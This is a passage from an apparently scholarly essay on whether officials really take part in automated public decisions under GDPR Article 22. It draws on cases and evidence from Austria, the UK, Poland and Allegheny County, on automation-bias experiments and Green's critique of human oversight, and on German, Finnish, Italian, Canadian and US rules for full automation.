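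Two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned an earlier judgment of the Federal Administrative Court and called for a fresh review. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse the ruling together with SCHUFA. On 1 September 2025 the lower court decided that the tool complied with the GDPR. One reason, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), was that advisers kept full decision-making authority. Mueller, in *Transparenz und Informationsrechte*, adds that they could depart from the calculated value. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) lists the service's other safeguards: a compulsory interview with each client, systematic training against bias, an ombuds office and the use of the tool as a second opinion.

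The compulsory interview, which would have saved Ruth, is probably the most valuable of these because it gives the adviser information the tool lacked. The ruling is less helpful on whether formal authority is enough when advisers seldom use it. The employment service had to delete its data after the ban, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the project will not return, so there will be no record of advisers using the tool over several years.

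Some of the most concrete requirements for a real check come from border cases decided under other laws. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, discusses a 2006 judgment against Spain. Spanish authorities had refused entry or a visa to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, only because Germany had entered alerts about them, without giving reasons, in a shared database. The Court of Justice held that Spain should have verified whether each person was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. The Spanish authorities had full power to decide otherwise but simply adopted Germany's alerts, which made the refusals unlawful.

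In 2022 the same court considered the automated screening of airline passengers. Five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 had been matched wrongly. As in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court required a person to review each match, and it added that the review needs clear rules and records that others can inspect. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes precedence. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would leave the reviewer little basis for checking it.

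### The British visa tool

The Home Office said that its visa streaming tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. The evidence for testing this claim is unusually good because the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) visited the offices that used the tool. ICIBI's 2017 report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, describes a decision tree of yes/no questions that rated each application green, amber or red. The table gives the results for visit visas in Croydon in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions managers expected an officer to make in a day.

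| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 |

Officers issued visas for nearly half of the red-rated applications, so a red rating did not lead to refusal "in almost all cases". Among applications to settle in the country, they approved a larger share of the reds (72.22%) than of the ambers (62.5%). After a later inspection, the inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, as quoted in EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*.

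The inspectors were less sure about the green applications, because they could not tell whether officers were assessing each one on its merits. By then Croydon was granting 99.5% of them, under daily targets and with little capacity for quality control. Seventy-five decisions in an eight-hour day leave about six minutes for each. In Istanbul the average for family visits reached 137 a day in late 2016, or just over three minutes each. Some of the staff who decided the lowest-risk applications had also received less training than regular officers. None of this proves that officers granted green applications without assessing them on their merits, because most of those applicants may have qualified.

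Foxglove, which represented the migrants' rights group in court, argued that the ratings influenced officers even when they did not bind them. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) sets out its argument. An officer who saw a red rating would tend to give more weight to whatever counted against the applicant. An officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the decision to a more senior colleague. Refusals also counted as "adverse events" against a nationality, which could put more of its citizens in the red group and so lead to more refusals.

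ICIBI found some support for this. Managers did not have to review a decision that agreed with the rating, except as part of general quality checks, so agreeing was easier. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that only allocated work. But officers clearly had the authority to disagree with the rating, since they did so more than 3,600 times in those two months, either by refusing applications rated green or by approving ones rated red.

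According to Foxglove, the 2017 report found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Neal (2023), a later inspector, describes the finding more cautiously in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, as a concern that the tool might become one. No court decided which account was right. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the government's lawyers wrote that redesigning the process did not mean accepting the allegations.

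On this evidence, the red decisions were hybrid, but it is unclear whether the green ones were. The discrimination complaint could still stand, because an unfair rating can bias a decision even when an official takes a real part in it. Article 22 is of little use to the applicant in that situation, so equality law was the better ground for the challenge.

Officials can still give an application proper consideration after it has been sorted by risk. Under the first replacement, staff checked four attributes, such as recent travel and the cost of the trip compared with the applicant's income. Applications that met at least three went to a junior decision maker and the rest to a more senior one. The Home Office later automated part of this and brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. Neal nevertheless found that, overall, officials were deciding applications on individual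 merit and considering the evidence soundly.

### Several stages before one signature

The visa tool had one automated stage and one human stage. Many procedures have more. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identify five complications that these procedures create for Article 22. For example, suppose Ruth's council scores 1,000 claims, pays the 700 with the lowest risk scores and sends the other 300 for data matching. Officials read most of the matched files carefully, but the software refuses 20 by itself because they show a particular kind of mismatch.

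An auditor who looked at the whole system would see plenty of human work, even though none of it went into the 20 people's cases. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each person's case, although regulators find it much easier to examine a system.

It is also hard to say which step counts as the decision. Ruth's refusal could date from the score that selected her, the match that found the account or the letter that informed her. SCHUFA allows a court to choose a step before the letter, but gives little guidance on choosing between the score and the match.

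Another question is whose effects count. For most of the 300, the score leads to nothing worse than an extra check. If Article 22 covers a score only when it does real harm, the council can't know on the day of scoring which of the 300 have the special rights. If a possible refusal is enough, all of them do, including those who never notice any effect.

An early automated stage can also rule out some outcomes before an official is involved. If 400 people apply for Discretionary Housing Payments and software passes a shortlist of 50 to an official, the software has decided the other 350 applications. This is true even if the official has every quality on the AEPD's list and spends an hour on each shortlisted file.

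Lastly, a rule about the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five complications. She adds that sorting in largely invisible systems can deprive people of the human judgment that Article 22 is supposed to secure. The GDPR's general duties, such as having a legal basis and being transparent, still apply to early stages that involve personal data.

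Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. They wrote before SCHUFA, which dealt with one version of the problem, where a single score nearly always settles the result. The ruling doesn't help much with a chain of five weak influences, none of which determines the result alone.

### An official who signs hundreds of outputs a day

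The official who approves a hundred refusals an hour has 36 seconds for each, so the approval will usually be a token gesture. But the time an official needs depends on the file. If a claimant has written on the form that her savings are far above the limit, half a minute is enough to read the figure and see that it rules her out. In Ruth's case, the form and the bank data disagree, and nobody can resolve that without asking her.

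The average time per file can therefore mislead. An official might spend two seconds on each of 95 files and ten minutes on each of the five with a mismatch, and still finish the hundred within the hour. This official has taken a real part in five decisions and hardly any in the others, although every letter went out after the same click. If Ruth's file was among the five, a human decided her case. A council that wants to rely on the official's involvement should be able to show which group her file was in.

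How often officials change the result is useful evidence of whether they are thinking, but a low rate may only mean that the software is usually right. Training doesn't prove that they are thinking either, since even a trained official might not be able to apply it in the 36 seconds that Ruth's had. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems, including measures against automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, after SCHUFA, an organisation can comply with those requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

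### A favourable decision without an official

If the software awards Ruth's neighbour everything he asked for and no official sees the claim, the decision is clearly solely automated. Palmiotto reads Article 22 as covering favourable decisions too, so the neighbour would have the special rights without needing them. Ruth, whose claim an official refused in a hurry, might need those rights but have to prove that the official had no real part in the decision.

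It is less clear whether Article 22 covers people whom such a system does not approve. An official decides their applications, so the final decision looks human, but software alone has denied them immediate approval. A few weeks' delay may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It should apply, however, if officials refuse almost everyone the software refers to them, because the referral would then play much the same role as OQ's credit score.

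## How often officials depart from what the system says

An official at Ruth Pell's council may have everything needed to question a proposed refusal and still approve almost every one. How often officials change a system's result should help to show whether they decide for themselves. The best-known figure comes from Poland, where job centre staff changed the computer's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Staff may change so few results because they sign whatever the system proposes, because its results are right, or because they steer it towards the result they want beforehand.

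### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, it gave points for 24 items. Eight of them, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the office's records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third profile, about one in three people, lost access to most of it. The counsellor could accept or change the profile the program assigned, which puts the system at step 3 of the five-step scale.

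The campaign group AlgorithmWatch made the override figure widely known. Its *Poland* puts the figure at "just under 1 in 100" and cites only "early statistics". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give a more exact number, 0.58% (about 1 in 170), and cite a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the directors of the job centres. Their later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), lists among its sources a letter from the minister to the directors dated 4 September 2015, which is probably the same one. The figure therefore seems to come from the ministry itself and to cover little more than the system's first year.

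That first year was unusual because offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. The ministry also found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is consistent with only 0.58% of results being changed. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, so a counsellor who profiled each of them once and changed 0.58% of the results would have made one or two changes.

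Counsellors had good reasons to avoid changing a profile. They had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could then check. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

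*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that before the reform, the groups with legal priority for help made up around 90% of the unemployed, but fewer than 13 in 100 registered people received a place on any programme in 2011. Counsellors therefore had a great deal of choice over whom to help, which helps explain why the ministry wanted to keep track of them. The ministry could not give orders to the job centres, which belonged to local government, but it could design their software.

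Officers using the British visa tool went against about 18% of its green and red ratings in early 2017, departing from it far more often than officials did with the Polish program. The comparison is rough because the Polish program produced the actual classification, while the British ratings were not proposed decisions.

It seems unlikely that the Polish counsellors agreed with the program so often because it was nearly always right. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined how the ministry had built it. They found unreliable data about the unemployed, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula that its makers had fitted to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. Still, nobody can say how many of the profiles were wrong, because the program was supposed to measure "employment potential" and there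 is no independent record of each person's true potential to compare with its results.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

The override figure also leaves out the influence counsellors had before the program calculated anything. They asked open questions but had to record the replies by choosing from a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. For the question about what made it hard for the person to take a job, the list had 22 answers. Homelessness was not among them, although people often mentioned it.

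Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that when a person's difficulty was not on the list, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills" if the problem was personal hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer.

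None of the ticked answers would count as an override. In their 2022 article, which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. Officials at step 3 can therefore have more influence than the statistics show. That influence did not always help the unemployed person. One counsellor exercised real judgment in putting a homeless man in the third profile, and the man lost access to most of the help on offer.

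The same could happen at Ruth's council. Suppose an official reads her form, guesses that the money belongs to her sister and leaves the account out before running the calculation. The software then proposes an award, which the official accepts. The council's records would show that the official agreed with the software, though the official had decided the case alone. Another official might enter an account twice by mistake and then approve the refusal that results.

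Not all counsellors made such efforts. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. A national average does not show these differences between offices. Flaszyńska writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling became routine over time.

### Justified and unjustified agreement

A low override rate can mean two very different things, as three invented benefit offices show. In each office, software proposes "award" or "refuse" for 1,000 claims, and officials approve or reverse each proposal. Each claim has one correct outcome, so a reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one.

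| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that officials reverse | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Right proposals that officials reverse | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Justified agreement | 989 | 899 | 810 |
| Unjustified agreement | 1 | 91 | 90 |
| Wrong final decisions | 2 | 92 | 180 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate. Officials in Office A catch nine of the software's ten mistakes, while officials in Office B catch nine of 100. The offices differ only in how often the software is wrong, which the override rate doesn't show.

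Office C's officials reverse 10% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones, as they would if they chose files at random. They seem the most independent because they reverse ten times as many proposals, but their office ends up with 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had approved everything. A target for overrides could therefore make decisions worse.

The table measures only whether officials improve the outcomes. An official can approve a correct refusal without reading the file, so even the 989 cases of justified agreement in Office A don't prove that anyone considered them.

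To find out which office it resembles, a council could take 200 claims at random and ask experienced officials to decide them again from the full files, without seeing the software's proposal or the first decision. If their answers were reliable, they would find about 18 wrongly approved proposals in Office B and probably none in Office A. This would take a lot of staff time, but the council would learn much more than from counting clicks.

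A small number of overrides can also have a large effect on a particular group. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) used a standard machine learning dataset to study an overseer who may depart from an algorithm's recommendations in only a limited share of cases. It found that the overseer could still affect the overall results significantly. For example, suppose officials change 20 of 1,000 recommendations about training courses, all to the disadvantage of single parents. If only 50 applicants are single parents, the officials have changed the outcome for 40% of them while overriding 2% of the recommendations.

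Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that someone may choose an algorithm to pursue a public goal, such as reducing unemployment among women, but officials with other priorities can defeat that goal without breaking any rule. One cautious method is to choose the algorithm that gives the best results if officials make the most damaging changes the rules allow. The experiment used a dataset and a model of the overseer, so it shows what officials could do, not how often they do it.

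### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores, so researchers could see what staff did in those cases, which the Polish statistics cannot show.

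Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green (2022) accepts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these staff overrode many of the errors, but most of the other evidence he reviews suggests that people fail to correct such errors.

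The Allegheny staff noticed when the output did not fit the rest of the case, which is what Ruth needs an official to do. They could compare the score with the details of the report. The need for approval did not stop them from disagreeing with the score, which suggests that paperwork can't be the whole explanation for the low rate in Poland.

However, the study covers only one tool in one county, and staff did not catch every mistake. The scores were wrong in the sense that they differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault. Even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction about a particular child. Staff who notice a glitch might still miss a flaw that affects every case in the same way, because no score would look out of place.

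### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers documented automation bias well before governments began using predictive scores in casework. Green, relying on studies from 1999 and 2010, describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Ruth's official would make this error by refusing her claim because the screen proposed it, despite a note on her form saying the money was her sister's. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An official might overlook a missing payslip in a neighbour's claim because the software had not flagged it.

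In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts in public-sector decisions. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, and another experiment with 904 participants also found no such difference.

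This null result comes from comparing an algorithm with a human expert, so it would look the same if participants trusted both too much. An official who accepts a wrong proposal from software might have accepted it just as readily from a colleague. The result would be equally bad for Ruth, but replacing the software with an expert adviser would not help.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. If officials behave like this, human review would protect some people less than others, because an official might question a doubtful fraud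 score for one claimant but accept the same score for another whose name suggests they belong to such a minority.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias but, unlike the second, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the scandal's effect from other differences between officials and the earlier participants. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone suggests.

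In another experiment, *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgment may reject bad advice, but they may also reject good advice that would have corrected a prejudice.

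A log may record that an officer followed the software when they would have sent a patrol to the same street anyway, so agreement does not prove deference. In all these experiments, nobody's job or benefit depended on the answer, and a questionnaire or mock-up can hardly reproduce the pressures on a counsellor with 60 people to see in a day.

### Green's objections to human oversight

Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, including the Allegheny tool. He sorted the documents by the human involvement they require. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that an official must keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

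His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions with a token approval. Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges make the opposite mistake and frequently depart from risk assessments, often to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The judges resemble Office C, where officials freely override the system and make the results worse.

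Green is also pessimistic about meaningful involvement. Judges already have the authority to disagree with a system's recommendations. Explanations are meant to help officials understand a system, but they sometimes make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Even people who don't simply defer to a risk score start to weigh risk more heavily than other considerations without noticing.

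An authority usually buys a system because it expects the system to do better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes, which can be harder than doing the original work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

This argument is strongest for predictions. Few officials can tell that a score of 0.8 for the risk of reoffending should have been 0.6. But Ruth's official only has to ask whose money is in the account, and Ruth can supply a fact that the software never had. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts about defendants or other uncertain outcomes, so it is less decisive for bound decisions in which the dispute is about a checkable fact. It does suggest that the official will often fail to ask about that fact.

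Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a poor investigation and said the technology had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to use the system had more control over the danger than the investigating detective did.

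For the same reason, Green distrusts policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight. Some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green thinks an algorithm that needs many corrections should be improved or withdrawn. The invented offices partly support his view, because a regulator who looked only at override rates would worry more about Office A, with two mistakes, than about Office C, with 180. But a very low rate is a good reason to check a sample of files, because Office B would look just like Office A.

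### The Austrian employment service

Austria's employment service is one of Green's examples of an agency that describes its algorithm inconsistently. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the result a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the algorithm used details including age, gender, health and care responsibilities to sort people into three groups. They say the aim was to direct more of the advisers' effort towards the middle group, who were most likely to benefit from help.

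The two positions need not contradict each other, since doctors also seek second opinions that they consider precise. It matters more how often advisers would have departed from the result, and in which cases, but the abandoned project left no figure like the Polish one. The courts therefore had to judge the advisers' independence by the rules they worked under. In 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court held that instructing staff not to accept the result without question was not enough to rule out that the result was decisive. The lower court later relied on the advisers' authority to decide, which the Polish counsellors also had on paper.

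### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an authority must justify a system before using it. He does not want authorities to abandon human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. The authority must explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for this kind of decision. If it plans to rely on officials to check the output, it must also produce evidence that they can do so and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It then publishes the justification for public review, and may use the system only after the review ends in approval.

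Ruth's council would have to show more than a procedure with an "approve" button. It might run a trial in which officials handled 500 old claims, 50 of them with deliberate data-matching errors, and report how many errors they found. If they found five, the council could not present their approval as a safeguard and might try a different procedure. Green mentions some evidence that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the output. An official who had to read Ruth's form and write down any questions first would be more likely to ask about the sister.

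The Polish case supports the idea that institutions can notice problems that individual staff don't correct. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The national audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then abolished the system. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of the profiles, which could not have ended the system, although many of them disliked it too. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

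Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give further reason to examine such systems early. They compared the algorithm with the law behind it and found that it departed from the law far more than translation into code required. In Poland, the ministry and the employment services largely made these choices, out of public view, whereas Bovens and Zouridis had expected power to pass to system designers. A counsellor with five minutes for an interview could not realistically have discovered that the classification departed from the law.

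But the Polish institutions acted only after the system was in use, and ending it took five years. Green's review would happen before a system is used, which would be better for the people in the third profile. It would take time and money, though, and a public body might still approve a bad system. The review also would not replace the official in an individual case. A review of the council's data matching could estimate how many tenants hold money for relatives, but it could not establish that Ruth is one of them.

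### Summaries and drafts from language models

The Polish, Austrian and American tools produced profiles or scores, and the Dutch experiments used predictions and recommendations. Officials could accept these or depart from them, so researchers could at least count the departures. Departures can be harder to count when officials use a language model, for example to condense Ruth's 40-page file into half a page or to draft the letter refusing her claim.

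Suppose the summary says that she failed to declare an account and is over the savings limit, but omits her note about her sister. The official reads the summary carefully and refuses the claim, which is reasonable given what it contains. The software made no recommendation that the official could override. It only supplied information, which is step 1 on the five-step scale, but it left out the one fact that might have led the official to phone her.

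When the system drafts a decision letter, counting the official's edits can be a misleading measure of independence. An official might rewrite half the sentences without changing the refusal, or turn it into an award by changing a single word. It would be more useful to record whether the official opened the original documents and whether the outcome changed.

The older experiments can help researchers decide what to test, but their results may not carry over. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, but explanations did not change the Dutch police officers' trust. A fluent draft that gives reasons for refusing Ruth could increase an official's trust or leave it unchanged. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of officials the same claims. One group would get the full files, and the other would get summaries from which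 the researchers had removed a decisive fact, along with access to the full files. The researchers could then count how many officials in the second group opened the files, and how many in each group wrongly refused the claim.

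## When the law allows a decision without an official, and on what terms

If job centre staff change fewer than 1 in 100 of a program's results, their managers may wonder whether they need the staff at all. Whether the law lets them do without staff depends on the country. Some laws allow full automation only if the legislature has approved it, or only where the official would have had no discretion. Others make it depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do, or allow automation widely and give people safeguards afterwards. Ruth Pell could make two applications that these laws would treat differently. Her housing benefit claim leads to a bound decision, while a Discretionary Housing Payment depends on the council's judgment.

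### Approval by the legislature

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. The paragraph is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but a person does not have to object for it to apply. An authority therefore needs an exception before it starts using a system that makes them.

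Article 22(2) provides three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Public authorities can rarely rely on contract or consent. People do not receive housing benefit under a contract. Consent must be freely given, and Ruth's would not be if the council refused to consider her claim without it. A public authority therefore usually needs a law that authorises the decision and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights.

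It is unclear how explicitly a law must authorise decisions without an official. A statute that puts councils in charge of housing benefit does not mention removing their officials. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law, but the article omits that word, so an authority with an old statute could argue that permission is implied. Requiring express permission seems better for decisions about benefits, because parliament would then have to discuss the change before it affects anyone. In Poland, job centres had already used the profiling tool for four years when the Constitutional Court objected to parliament's lack of involvement.

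If a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, Article 22 also requires either the person's explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The article does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions. A member state could authorise software to award discretionary payments without an official, as long as the state provided safeguards, or it could forbid this.

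### Germany's two conditions

According to Ferrari Zumbini, Germany has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only when no discretion is involved. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act is slightly stricter. A legal provision must permit the automated decision, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is the latitude to judge whether a vague legal standard is met. For example, an examiner has no discretion to pass a bad exam answer, but two competent examiners could still disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

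Even a simple bound decision can be automated only if a provision permits it. German law contains such provisions for online vehicle registration, among other things. Section 35a does not allow such permission where there is discretion. A city could not get round this by adopting a guideline, such as one that awards £20 a week to every tenant with more than six weeks of rent arrears. The statute would still give the city a choice, and the city would still have to consider a tenant whose situation the guideline did not foresee.

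If Ruth lived in Germany, her benefit claim would fall under the separate procedural code for social security, not section 35a. Section 31a of that code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under a similar rule in the tax code, one such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in the tax return's field for further information. If a benefit form had the same field and Ruth wrote "the savings belong to my sister" in it, her claim would go to an official.

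Section 31a also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated procedure would not have found. It does not mention discretion, although the need to weigh someone's circumstances is an obvious reason to involve an official. The rule is weak because software usually has to detect such reasons. If the program compares only the total savings with the limit, it will not refer Ruth's claim to an official.

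### Finland's advance assessment

The Finnish tax authority was issuing automated decisions on a large scale before any general law governed them. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the practice lacked an adequate legal basis. Parliament responded by adding to the Administrative Procedure Act a new chapter 8b, which has been in force since May 2023.

Under Finland's section 53e, an authority may automate the decision of a case that contains nothing requiring case-by-case consideration. The authority must identify in advance which circumstances do require it and write its processing rules accordingly. Germany's section 35a instead makes automation depend on the kind of power the authority has. A Finnish authority could automate a discretionary grant for applicants whose situation leaves nothing to weigh, but it would have to keep an official for a bound decision with a disputed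 fact, such as who owns Ruth's savings.

The section also allows an official to assess any part of a case that needs individual consideration and leave the rest to the software. In Ruth's case, an official would ask about the account, record that the money was her sister's and let the program calculate the benefit. This is a hybrid decision in which the official handles the one difficult question.

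Section 53f adds that a person who receives an automated decision must be able to ask for internal review. The main exception is for decisions that grant what the person asked for, since that person has little reason to object. Separate rules on information management require the authority to document the system, adopt a formal decision to start using it and name those responsible. These records would show who had approved the list of cases if it turned out, for example, that nobody had considered relatives' savings.

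The Finnish law requires people to write the processing rules, so a machine-learning system cannot make the decision. France's Constitutional Council set a related limit in 2018, when it held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A model that no longer changes after training might still meet the French test. It would have difficulty meeting the Finnish one, because a score produced by thousands of numerical weights is hard to describe as a processing rule derived from the statute.

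### AI as support only in Italy

Italy's Law 132/2025 goes further than the German and Finnish rules, at least for artificial intelligence. Its first aim is to promote the technology. Ferrari Zumbini notes that, under the law, public authorities should use AI to work more efficiently and speed up their procedures, while making sure that people can understand how the AI operates and trace its use. Article 14 then limits AI to supporting administrative decisions. The person responsible for a decision keeps the power to make it and remains solely responsible for the result.

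On the five-step scale, this rules out step 5 for AI and also the automated part of step 4. It would apply to Ruth's bound decision as much as to a discretionary payment. But the law doesn't set a minimum for what the official must do, so an Italian office where someone approves a hundred refusals an hour could claim to comply. The provision on responsibility may even leave that official worse off, because they would have to answer for decisions they hadn't had time to read.

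The rule also depends on what counts as AI. The Italian law takes its definition from the EU's AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that adds up savings and compares the total with a limit is probably excluded. Italy therefore seems to forbid decisions made entirely by learned systems, and to leave simpler programs to the principles its administrative courts developed earlier.

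### The effect of a wrong decision

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, a department must assess a system before using it to make or assist with decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Can software decide alone? |
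|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | No |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | No |

At levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. One of the many questions in the questionnaire is whether the system will replace a human decision that required judgment or discretion. A "yes" raises the score but does not by itself rule out automation, whereas under section 35a in Germany it would.

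The score also reflects what the department does to reduce the danger. If its answers about these measures earn at least 80% of the possible points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that scores 55% would be at level III, but with good enough consultation, testing and documentation, its score falls below 50% and it moves to level II, where no official has to make the decision. The measures may well justify this, but they have to make up for the loss of a person who could have noticed something unusual in a single file.

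The system that refused Ruth would be hard to rate. A refusal of benefit is reversible in one sense, because the council can pay the arrears later. But if Ruth loses her flat in the meantime, paying her the money will not get it back. An assessor might choose level II if they consider only the refusal, or level III if they consider eviction.

The rules for American federal agencies also depend on a decision's effects. A 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to maintain human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights, to notify those it harmed and, in many cases, to let them opt out. Ferrari Zumbini rightly contrasts this rights-oriented framework with the more deregulatory approach of 2025, but M-25-21, which replaced the memorandum in April 2025, kept requirements on oversight and appeals. These cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal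 basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. They apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid them by having an official sign off.

For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum drops the earlier general duties to notify people and offer an opt-out. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum does not forbid agencies from letting software make the first decision alone. It binds only federal agencies, but the states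 administer many American benefits.

### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

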